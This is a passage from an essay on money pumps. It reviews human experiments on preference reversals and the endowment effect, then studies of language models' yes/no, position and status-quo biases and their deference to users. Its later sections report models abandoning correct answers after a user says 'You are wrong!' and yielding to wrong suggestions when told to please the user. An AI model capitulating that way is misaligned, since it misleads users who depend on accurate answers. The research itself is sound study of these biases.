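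The rule applies to the professor whom the dean talked into three changes of contract. If the criteria are rank and salary, and the professor starts with the full professorship at $5,000, the professor rejects the assistant professorship at $6,000 because its rank is lower, even though it pays more. The series ends with that first offer, so the dean makes nothing.

The same holds for any circle and any number of criteria. Suppose that an agent has A and w dollars, that each trade costs a dollar, and that more money raises every score if nothing else changes. To go from A to B to C and back to A, the agent would have to find that, on every criterion i,

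uᵢ(B, w − 1) ≥ uᵢ(A, w)

uᵢ(C, w − 2) ≥ uᵢ(B, w − 1)

uᵢ(A, w − 3) ≥ uᵢ(C, w − 2).

Together these lines imply uᵢ(A, w − 3) ≥ uᵢ(A, w), which contradicts the assumption about money. So at least one of the three trades must fail the test, and the agent refuses it. The agent may well pay for one or two improvements, but nobody can leave it holding A again with less money.

The argument relies only on the rule for discarding options, not on the total that the agent maximises when it chooses freely, so the rule would protect an agent whose free choices ran in a circle just as well. The drawback is that a professor who has the full professorship at $5,000, but would freely choose the associate post at $5,500 over it, will refuse to swap and so miss a post they would have liked better.

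Real people are less strict than this. A mug isn't better than a bar of chocolate in every respect, but 10% of Knetsch's students gave up the chocolate for it. A less strict rule still gives some protection against money pumps. The sellers in the two mug experiments wanted about twice what the choosers thought a mug was worth. Someone who swaps only for an item that seems worth at least twice the one in hand won't complete a cycle of trades if any trade in it offers less than that.

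### Saying yes to statements and no to swaps

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence. Some agree with both a statement and its opposite. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick has put the size of the effect at about 10%. People don't have a general inclination to say no, so something else must explain why nine out of ten of Knetsch's students turned down an offer.

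Effort is one possible reason, since agreeing is probably the easiest way to deal with a statement, while doing nothing is the easiest way to deal with a swap. In Knetsch's experiment, a student who wasn't paying attention kept the mug. But Kahneman and colleagues had their students put a cross under either "I will sell" or "I will not sell" at each price. Keeping the mug then took as much work as selling it, and the gap was just as large.

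The other party's interests may matter more. Agreeing with a survey statement doesn't require giving anything away. In a swap, people exchange something with another party, and most adults have learned that a stranger who proposes a swap usually expects to gain from it.

Both tendencies can also affect a single answer. Loomes and colleagues worked out students' prices by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a buyer would pay £6 or a seller would accept £6. A student who leans towards "yes" will agree to pay too much as a buyer and accept too little as a seller. Acquiescence should therefore push selling prices down towards buying prices, or below them. In the first round, though, the mean selling price of the riskier bet was £5.39 and the mean buying price was £3.93. If these students were inclined to say yes, something stronger outweighed that inclination, whether attachment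 to the bet or a habit of hard bargaining.

The acceptance bias in a trade is therefore the tendency to agree minus the reluctance to trade. In people, the reluctance is usually stronger. The balance could easily be different in an assistant model, which has been rewarded for pleasing replies and has never owned anything.

### Lichtenstein tries the pump on a student

In 1968, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported preference reversals, which seem to make people vulnerable to a money pump. They used pairs of bets, one offering a large chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

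In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein questions a male college student about exactly this inconsistency. The transcript carries no date. It is an excerpt from a half-hour interview that followed an experiment with two bets:

- Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise loses 100.

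The bets are worth almost the same on average, 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student had chosen B in all three comparisons. He had also priced each bet three times, giving 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B.

Lichtenstein asks the participant whether it bothers him that he bid more for the bet he doesn't want. He finds it a little strange, but it doesn't bother him. She says some people would call the pattern unreasonable and asks whether she can persuade him that it is irrational. He doubts it but invites her to try. When she fails to persuade him, she proposes what she calls a money pump game.

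| Trade | Student then holds | Student's points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No bet | 0 |
| Pays 550 points for A | A | −550 |
| Swaps A for B | B | −550 |
| Sells B for 401 points | No bet | −149 |

He agrees to all three trades. After the second, he remarks that he is losing money, but he still sells B. When Lichtenstein points out that she is now 149 points ahead, he laughs and asks how many times they are going to do this. Instead of repeating the trades, she explains that she could continue indefinitely, and he says he sees the point, so it is unknown whether he would have paid a second time.

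The experimenter clearly influenced these acceptances. For the first trade, Lichtenstein tells the student that he ought to be willing to pay 550 points, and afterwards she asks him to confirm that this was reasonable. For the second, she suggests that he would rather have B. He could refuse either trade only by contradicting something he had told her minutes before. Midway through, she says that she is pushing him "very hard". At the end, she says that she has pushed him as far as she can "short of actually insulting you", and he agrees.

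The price in the first trade is another reason for doubt. The student objects that lowering his bid for A to 399 would mean being willing to part with it for 399 points, so he seems to think of a bid as a selling price. Lichtenstein asks him to pay his bid of 550 points for A, and he says that would be reasonable. Sellers in the mug experiments wanted about twice what buyers would pay, so a person who wouldn't sell A for less than 550 points could sensibly refuse to buy it at that price.

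But deference doesn't explain everything he does. When Lichtenstein suggests that he lower his price for A, he answers that this wouldn't be right, because the bet isn't worth less to him. After the game he concedes that he might change something if he had time to think, but when she asks whether he could honestly be happier playing A, he says no. He had also chosen B three times before anyone questioned him, so the swap of A for B probably reflects a preference.

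The participant gave way on the trades but largely held firm on his opinions. Perhaps the trades were easier to concede because they were only part of a demonstration, and nothing in the transcript suggests that losing points would affect him outside it. Saying he preferred A, however, would have meant saying something untrue about himself. If so, his acceptances are a worse guide to what he wanted than his answers to direct questions. Lichtenstein could have tested this by making the mirrored offer of A for B.

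### How many people have preferences to exploit

The student's inconsistency is common. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reproduces the counts from Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiment. In 441 of 1,038 observations, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. They made the opposite reversal in 32, for a total reversal rate of 45.6%. In later replications, the rate ranged from 22% to 54%.

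Careless mistakes around a stable preference could produce some of these reversals, and Lichtenstein and Slovic devised a test of whether they could produce all of them. Suppose that a fraction q of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that everyone makes independent random errors, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of observations that consistently favour the safer and the riskier bet, and let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

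q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

With the counts from 1971, the right-hand side is 0.29. But q(1 − q) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when people are evenly divided. So no stable preference with random errors of this kind fits the data exactly, and the mismatch is too large to be explained by chance.

Those bets were hypothetical. When Berg and colleagues played the bets out without paying anyone, the reversal rate fell only from 41% to 39%, but the pattern of reversals changed, and random error could no longer be ruled out as an explanation. They suggest that people can keep score once they see outcomes, which gives the bets a weak form of induced value. A trade offer in which nobody delivers anything is more like the hypothetical bets.

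A preference reversal is also an inconsistency between two kinds of task, choosing and pricing. Circular preferences are much rarer when people only make choices. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) asked 127 students to choose between a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50 and a certain $37, two at a time. Nine students gave circular answers the first time, but only two of them repeated their circle when given the same choices with the options' positions reversed. The researchers concluded that the data were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences and making occasional errors.

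People are still not consistent in every respect. Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, gave 41 students linked problems in which they divided a budget between two risky assets, with later prices that depended on their earlier choices. Only 49% of the choices exactly satisfied the standard condition for consistency. An exact test counts even the smallest slip as a failure, so this figure overstates how inconsistent the students were. It still suggests that an adversary could find contradictions to exploit in many people, if those people would accept the necessary trades.

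### Pumps that people could not refuse

Some experimenters made the trades compulsory so that people could not turn them down. As Loomes and colleagues describe it, Chu and Chu (1990) had people choose between bets and price them, then forced anyone whose answers were inconsistent through a cycle of losing trades. People who went through this repeatedly soon gave answers that nobody could exploit, even with new pairs of bets.

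This design is less open to the doubts about Lichtenstein's student. Participants don't accept any trades, so a wish to please the experimenter cannot lead them to agree to one. Their losses follow mechanically from prices and choices they have already stated. The experiment therefore does not show whether they would have agreed to the trades, which a money pump outside the laboratory requires.

Later studies by Cherry, Shogren and others, which Loomes and colleagues summarise, found that people whom the experimenters had pumped became more consistent even about imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier lotteries. The same effect appeared when the experimenters only explained money pumps with made-up examples and took no money from anyone. People may have understood that their preferences were costly and reconsidered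 them, or they may have learned which answers the experimenter considered foolish.

People do learn from a visible loss, but Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results apply much to ordinary markets, where nobody takes your money a few minutes after an inconsistent answer and shows you why. Their own auctions had no such penalty, and market experience did not make the students' preferences consistent. In the first round, 59 of the 175 students had selling prices that contradicted their choice between the two bets, and in the sixth round 61 did. With buying prices, the number rose from 49 to 53. Yet the same six rounds removed most of the gap between selling and buying prices for the riskier bet.

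Loomes and colleagues observe that transparent money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid them through simple habits, such as not responding to unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Like insisting on a clear improvement before trading, such a habit protects people equally well whether or not their preferences are circular. But it depends on being free to ignore whoever makes the offer, and an assistant model normally answers everyone who writes to it.

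## Which way language models lean when asked to accept or change

Most of the relevant experiments ask models questions and don't propose trades. In these experiments, many models lean strongly toward yes or no when they answer yes-or-no questions, but the direction differs between models and sometimes between two wordings of the same question. One might expect the models to say yes too often, because developers train them to give replies that people like. A smaller group of experiments tests whether models hold on to what they have, as people do, and the results conflict.

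### Rewording legal questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for acquiescence with 7,595 questions about legal texts, each worded in five ways. The questions came from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In one task, the neutral question was what type of sentence the model had been given, with "Definition" and "Other" as the allowed answers. The yes/no question was whether the sentence defined a term. The other three wordings began "Do you agree that", "Don't you agree that" and "Do you disagree that". An acquiescent model would answer "yes" to the yes/no question more often than it answered "Definition" to the neutral one.

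In English, the yes/no wording had the opposite effect, raising the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The largest rise was in Mistral Small 24B. Under the neutral wording, it chose the first category 2,704 times and the second 690 times. Under the yes/no wording, it said "yes" 1,306 times and "no" 2,088 times. The German and Polish answers also changed with the wording, but in no consistent direction.

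Braun concludes that the models lean towards answering "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The "disagree" wording tests this best, because there "no" means that the sentence is a definition. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that wording with the number of second-category answers to the neutral one, and finds more "no" answers in four of the five models. This comparison is hard to justify, because a model that kept to its neutral answers would say "no" as often as it had said "Definition". Every model said "no" less often than that. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said it 1,390 times, when matching its neutral answers would have meant saying it 2,915 times.

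Braun's English counts look quite different when sorted by meaning. The first four columns of figures show the share of answers that denied the property asked about, for example that the sentence is a definition. The last column shows the share of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" wordings combined.

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" to the last two |
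|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% | 49% |

Every model denied the property more often under the new wordings than under the neutral one, even when denying it required answering "yes". A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so it answers "yes" 50% of the time across the pair. Four models answered "yes" at least 60% of the time, so if they leaned towards either word, it was "yes". Some of this may be confusion, since "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" is an awkward question. A general bias towards "no" should have pushed the last column below 50%, but only GPT-4o was below 50%, by one point.

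Part of the shift towards denial occurs because the neutral wording itself produced biased answers, and the yes/no question removed that bias in at least one task. The task is to decide whether a contract clause caps a party's liability, and exactly half of the clauses do. When the choices were "Cap" and "Uncapped", Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of the 1,246 clauses. When asked whether the clause specifies a cap, it answered "yes" for 456 of them, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. This task accounts for 785 of the 912 affirmative answers that the model lost across all the English tasks when the wording changed.

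Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about trades. It used only legal texts, although some of the tasks were closer to linguistics than to law. Each wording had only one version. The instruction always named "Yes" before "No", so a model that tends to pick the last option would look like one that tends to answer "No".

### The yes-no bias in moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and people the same moral dilemmas and reworded the closing question so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. The models often answered both versions with the same word, and most models leaned towards "no". People's answers depended far less on the wording. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did.

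When someone asks "Do you accept this swap?", answering "no" also leaves everything as it is, so a refusal could come from a leaning toward "no" or a leaning toward keeping things as they are. If "no" is printed second, the refusal could also come from a leaning toward the second option.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these influences, using the same stories for nineteen of twenty dilemmas and an adapted version for the other. In each dilemma, the first option breaks a moral rule for a better outcome and the second follows the rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million requests.

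Huang first measured each model's stance on the two courses without asking a yes-or-no question. The model rated how acceptable each course was on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and Huang varied the wording and the direction of the scale. The stance is the difference between the average ratings of the two courses, and it runs from −1 to +1. Equivalent ways of asking for a rating moved it by only 0.10 to 0.21, while the biases in yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. So the models' stances were fairly stable, and the yes-or-no format distorted them.

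The next step changed one word in the question, from "Do you approve" to "Do you oppose", and also changed the order of the answers, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Let d be the rate at which a model endorses a course when "yes" expresses the endorsement, minus the rate when "no" does. A model with no leaning has d = 0. Huang then splits d, as measured with "yes" printed first, into two parts:

position = ½(d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

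word = ½(d with "yes" first + d with "no" first).

As with mirrored offers, comparing the two orders separates a pull towards the first option from a pull towards "yes", because only the first changes sign when the order is reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had the largest apparent bias of any configuration. With "yes" first, its d was −0.91, meaning that it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course when doing so required saying "yes". With "no" first, the published figures imply a d of −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and the remaining −0.21 in the "yes"-first order is the effect of position.

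The word part still mixes two possible effects, since a model may avoid the word "yes" or avoid agreeing to whatever the question proposes. Huang separated them by replacing the words with letters, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no". The experiment varied the verb, the letter that meant yes and the printed order independently, which gave eight versions. If a model picks whichever letter means yes, both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes, its choice cannot come from a letter or a position. Huang calls this verdict attachment.

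| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Positive figures mean a pull towards "yes", the first option or an affirmative verdict. The two Claude models appear to reject almost everything because they avoid the word "yes" and prefer the option listed last. Their pull towards either verdict is indistinguishable from zero, though both estimates rest on incomplete data because some answers were unusable. GPT-5.6 Luna has almost no apparent bias and would pass a test that only swapped "approve" and "oppose". When letters replace the words, however, it has the strongest pull towards affirming of all the configurations. It may be drawn to the affirmative verdict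 but away from the word "yes", so that the two effects nearly cancel when it has to use the word.

That result depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. In a further test, Huang swapped the whole question instead of the verb. In most dilemmas, one version asked about the first course of action and the other about the second, so the model did not have to say whether it opposed anything. Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the estimates were compatible with zero. Luna's tendency to affirm may therefore be related to the word "oppose", and is probably not a readiness to agree to any proposal.

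### When a leaning matters

The biases were largest in dilemmas where the model had no clear opinion. Where it strongly favoured one course, it gave consistent answers in every wording. To describe this, Huang uses a logistic formula like the one for trades. With θ for the model's stance, and plus or minus depending on the wording,

log-odds of endorsing = (θ ± m) / s.

Here m is the size of the bias, on the same scale as the stance, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. In the notation for trades, 1/s corresponds to b, the sensitivity to value, and m/s to a, the acceptance bias.

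The formula shows why a small measured bias can have several causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so a bias could easily have shown up. Its word bias was still close to zero, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. The fit gives it a word bias of −1.2 in log-odds and an opposing position bias of +0.4, but both were hard to see because the model strongly favored one option in most of the dilemmas. A log-odds bias of −1.2 would lower an acceptance rate of 50% to 23%. Similarly, a model that strongly prefers one item will decline to trade it away whatever its bias, so trades between very unequal items reveal little about acquiescence.

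Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove all of them. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its apparent bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position bias from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word bias remained. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning setting, while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Asking a model to reason also doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies.

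Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, and had other models record the option chosen in each reply. The models nearly always committed to an option, and their choices agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87), so a model with a strong yes-no bias can still have consistent opinions.

Cheung and colleagues were right that rewording a question can reverse a model's answer, since every one of the 23 configurations had at least one detectable bias. But models as a class do not lean towards "no". Luna leans towards affirming, at least in some wordings, and Claude Sonnet 5 is biased towards the word "yes". Newer and larger models were not reliably less biased. Huang tested different models from those in the 2025 study, so it is still unknown how much of the earlier bias came from the word, the position or the verdict. Huang's comparisons also do not test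 the preference for inaction, because they hold the story fixed and change only the form of the question. The evidence is narrow in subject matter, since the million requests give precise figures for only twenty dilemmas.

### The order of the options

Experimenters easily overlook position bias. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias leaned towards the last. The same model could lean the other way with different pairs of labels, and in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the direction reversed when letters replaced "yes" and "no". Experimenters therefore cannot measure a model's position bias in one format and subtract it from results in another.

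The order of the options can also produce results that look sensible. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models almost always chose the known urn. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B chose each urn about half the time because it largely followed the order in which the options appeared, which the researchers had randomised. Its choices therefore looked like indifference between the urns, which would be a reasonable attitude to the problem.

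If every offer in a trade experiment ends with "accept or decline", a model that always picks the first option will accept every trade, and one that always picks the last will decline every trade. Swapping the items being traded does not help, because "accept" still comes first in both versions of the offer. The measured acceptance bias then includes this position bias, which the experimenter may mistake for politeness or caution.

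The answer format also matters in other ways. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares four formats in several languages, from a free sentence to a letter that stands for a complete statement. The letter format is especially useful for trades because it removes the "yes" that a model might tend to give. For example, A can mean "I keep the mug" and B can mean "I take the pen".

### Do models prefer the current option?

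The way a model leans when answering questions is weak evidence of whether it would be reluctant to give up an item, because questions don't give it anything to keep. To study that, researchers have borrowed from experiments on people's reluctance to trade.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, adapted one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's imaginary decisions. A national commission divides its budget between making cars safer and making highways safer, and the model chooses one of four splits, from 70% for cars and 30% for highways to the reverse. Each version of the question presents a different split as the current budget. The researchers first gave the model one of twelve views on the importance of the two programmes and told it whether it owned a car. Each of the 24 resulting characters saw all four versions. This would be a poor design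 with people, who would notice the manipulation, but a model has no memory of the other versions.

All five language models favoured whatever option was the status quo. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which being the status quo adds a constant to an option's attractiveness, on the log-odds scale. They could use that constant to calculate how often a language model would keep the present budget if all four splits were otherwise equally attractive. An unbiased model would keep it 25% of the time.

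| Model | Added log-odds | Keeps the present budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.91 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 31% |

The corresponding figure for Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students was about 38%, averaged over all their questions. So GPT-4o had a weaker status-quo bias than people, while the other models had a similar or slightly stronger one. The table has two pairs of older and newer models from the same developer, and the newer model had the weaker bias in both, but two pairs are weak evidence of a trend. The models were also less likely to choose splits that were further from the current one.

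If the same constants applied to a choice between keeping an item and swapping it, they would give an acceptance bias between −0.3 and −0.9. A bias of that size would hinder a money pump, though much less than the −2.1 of the students in Knetsch's mug and chocolate experiment.

A model playing a cautious voter may behave quite differently when a user offers the model itself a swap, so the constants may not carry over. The budget belongs to a commission, so the model has nothing of its own to lose. Horton and colleagues also say explicitly that they use models to simulate people, not to study the models themselves, and a good simulation of a person should include the person's status-quo bias. The original study is famous and has been in print since 1988, so the models were probably trained on text about it.

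### Selling for less than one would pay

The first test of the endowment effect on a chatbot seemed to find the effect as strong as it is in people. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to take the perspective of a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found an identical one. A museum would like one of them. The model chose to keep the first coin in 37 of 40 trials, as did 34 of 40 people. It most often cited sentimental value as the reason.

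The test is now mainly of historical interest, because of its design as well as the model's age. The collector owns both coins and has to give one up, so the experiment compares long ownership with short ownership, and the model had no option to keep both. The prompt also encouraged the model to write what a collector would say, and a collector would naturally talk about sentimental value.

Tak and colleagues ran a test closer to the mug experiments and found the reverse of the human pattern. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, for its selling price and its buying price for ordinary objects, using otherwise identical descriptions. The selling prices were systematically lower than the buying prices. The researchers saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and the selling prices remained lower overall when they framed the task in other ways.

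The acceptance formula shows what such a gap would mean for trades. Suppose an item is worth u dollars to an agent with sensitivity b and acceptance bias a. The agent is equally likely to accept or refuse a purchase at price p when b(u − p) + a = 0, and a sale when b(p − u) + a = 0. These equations give

buying price = u + a/b

selling price = u − a/b

selling price − buying price = −2a/b.

When people ask more for a mug than they would pay, a is negative. In Kahneman and colleagues' mug market, the median asking and buying prices differed by $2.50 to $3.00, so a/b was between about −$1.25 and −$1.50. When an agent would pay more than it asks, a is positive, and the agent accepts trades that lose it a little money whether it is buying or selling.

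An agent that would pay more for an item than it would sell it for is open to a simpler money pump than a cycle of three items, because this one needs only a single item. If the agent would pay ten dollars for a mug and sell the same mug for eight, a trader can sell it the mug, buy it back and keep two dollars, and can repeat this for as long as the agent keeps trading. People who show the endowment effect can't be exploited this way, because they ask more for an item than they would pay for it.

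Tak and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be so helpful that the models default to fair prices and suppress any interest of their own. This fits the gap in the data, since a considerate seller asks for less and a considerate buyer offers more. But the model may instead have treated the question as a request for typical prices and recalled that people usually get less for used goods than they pay in a shop. The prices it named may also not reflect what it would accept in a real trade, since nobody offered it the object.

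In the same study, the researchers offered Qwen3-4B a series of gambles to accept or reject, each with equal chances of a gain and a loss, and found little evidence of loss aversion. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that loss aversion causes the endowment effect, a model without it lacks the main thing that protects people from a money pump. However, the model's willingness to accept was easy to change, and it rejected every gamble when the prompt told it to act as if it were afraid.

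The status-quo and price experiments point in opposite directions, and no study has run both on the same models. One difference is that the status-quo prompt mentions nobody who gains or loses from the commission's choice of budget, whereas a price always affects the other party to the trade. A model might therefore prefer the current option when only its own choice is at stake but give way on price when another person would benefit. That would be nearly the opposite of the pattern in people, who bargain harder with strangers than with themselves. This explanation is speculative, but an experimenter could test it by varying who gains from the trade.

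### From answers to trades

The evidence gives no reason to assume that a model will accept offers too readily or too rarely, but it suggests that the wording of an offer can matter more than the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning is the most extreme example. Suppose its bias on moral dilemmas carried over unchanged to trades about which it has no preference, with acceptance rates for the two wordings equally far above and below 50%. With "yes" as the first option, it would accept about 4.5% of offers that end with "Do you accept?" and 95.5% of those that end with "Do you refuse?" It would accept all three trades in a cycle about once in ten thousand attempts with the first wording and 87% of the time with the second. A researcher who tried only one wording would therefore find the model either very hard or very easy to exploit, depending on which wording they chose.

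The prediction for GPT-5.6 Luna depends on which of Huang's tests the trade experiment more closely resembles. Changing "Do you accept?" to "Do you refuse?" is like changing "approve" to "oppose", a test in which Luna showed a large tendency to affirm once letters had replaced the words. Making a pair of mirrored offers is more like exchanging the whole question, a test in which that tendency almost disappeared. Luna would therefore probably not accept both mirrored offers, but it might say that it accepts a trade and, in another conversation, that it refuses the same trade.

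Predictions about reluctance to trade are weaker. The status-quo results from Horton and colleagues' experiment, in which models acted as members of the public, suggest that models would hesitate slightly before swapping. The prices from Tak and colleagues' experiment, in which models spoke for themselves, suggest that they would give items up too cheaply. An assistant model in a trade experiment usually speaks for itself too, so the prices are more relevant, but they come mainly from a very small model.

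None of these experiments offered a model a swap of one item for another at a fee and then offered the reverse swap. Results could differ for such trades. Whether a clause caps liability has a correct answer, so a bias in judging it shows up mainly as error. A model is more likely to be undecided when choosing between a mug and a pen, because neither choice is correct, and wording changes answers most when a model is undecided. The fee might instead weaken the bias, if a model treats any pointless payment as a mistake to avoid. Each question in these studies also stood alone, while a money pump requires a model to accept several offers in a row.

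The largest difference may be that a trade offer comes from someone who seems to want a particular answer. Neither Huang's questions nor the legal questions contain an opinion for the model to agree with, so they give little indication of which answer would please the user.

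## Deference to the person who makes the offer

An assistant model may accept a trade to help the user, because it assumes the user knows better, or because it is playing the part the scene seems to call for, as a volunteer on stage goes along with the magician. The model accepts in all three cases, so an experimenter has to identify the cause by finding out what makes it stop accepting.

### What would make the model stop

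Suppose the model holds a mug and a user offers a pen for it. If the model accepts in order to help, its answer depends on what the user wants. It should therefore keep the mug if the user says they would rather keep the pen and are only making the offer because a colleague asked them to. It probably isn't enough for the user to say that they don't mind either way, since polite people say that even when they do mind. (Whether a wish to please is itself a preference is a separate question.)

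Developers can also use instructions to strengthen or weaken a model's wish to please. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, gave six models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The instructions told the models to give the highest priority either to accuracy or to making the user feel satisfied, understood and agreed with. All six models gave in to the wrong suggestion more often when told to please, although for Qwen3-Max the difference could be due to chance. The published estimates imply that, compared with the instruction to be accurate, the instruction to please doubled Qwen3-Max's odds of giving in and multiplied GPT-5's by almost ten.

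An effect of that size would matter a great deal in a money pump. A model that accepts each swap half the time completes a circle of three swaps 12.5% of the time. If its odds of accepting rose as much as GPT-5's odds of giving in, it would complete the circle 74% of the time. But An and colleagues had no condition with ordinary instructions, so they didn't measure how deferential the models are by default. Telling a model to make the user feel agreed with is also close to telling it to agree.

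If the model accepts because it thinks the user is better informed, the user's wishes shouldn't affect its decision. The model should stop deferring once each item has an induced value, or once it learns that a coin toss determined the offer, since a random offer gives no information about which item is better.

Role-playing is harder to eliminate. Models learn from text in which scenes usually go a certain way: a shopkeeper sells, a volunteer in an experiment does what the experimenter proposes, and a market trader turns down the opening price. A model that follows such a script may accept a swap even if nobody gains from it and nobody has special knowledge of the items. To prevent this, the experimenter has to change the scene, perhaps by presenting the same swap as a line in a stock list or as the opening bid in a tough negotiation. But every prompt sets some scene, so the experimenter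 can only try several and see whether the answers change.

### When a user says the model is wrong

Most of the evidence on deference comes from conversations in which a user disputes a factual answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, right or wrong, they replied "Are you sure?" in one continuation of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, without giving reasons or hints.

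| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

After "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, while Gemini 3 Pro only went from 169 to 166.

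Giving way to an objection isn't always unreasonable, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after an objection = odds before × P(objection if right) / P(objection if wrong).

An average answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had odds of 131 to 69, or 1.9 to 1, of being right. If users are more than 1.9 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, such an answer is more likely to be wrong than right once a user objects to it. This is probably true of most real users. Gemini 3 Pro's odds were 5.5 to 1, so it had better reason to keep its answers. The researchers objected to every answer, so their objections were no evidence that an answer was wrong, but the models had no way to detect this.

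Accuracy can't explain the whole difference, though. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same number of correct answers, but after "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2 lost 30 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 93. Evidence that an answer is probably wrong also doesn't identify the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only 11 of its 69 wrong answers.

GPT-5.2 is the odd case, because it lost 72 correct answers after a simple question but only 30 after a contradiction. A contradiction expresses more displeasure and makes a stronger claim to know better, so a model that wanted to please the user or respected the user's knowledge should have lost more answers after the contradiction. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that different challenges trigger different conversational habits learned in training, which would make this a case of role-play. Perhaps "Are you sure?" usually comes just before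 a correction in the training conversations. However, the researchers tried only one wording of each challenge and did not include a neutral request to answer again, so some answers may have changed simply because the model answered twice.

Firmness can also come from treating every answer as certain. Saadat and Nemzer asked the models for their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100, added the figure when the answer was right, subtracted it when it was wrong, and took the average. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, which they read as good calibration, but a model that is right 84.5% of the time and always claims a confidence of 100 would get the same score (84.5 − 15.5 = 69). Gemini 3 Pro's responses to "You are wrong!" are better evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since it fixed 35% of the wrong ones and lost only 8% of the right ones.

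### Being asked again and being told one is wrong

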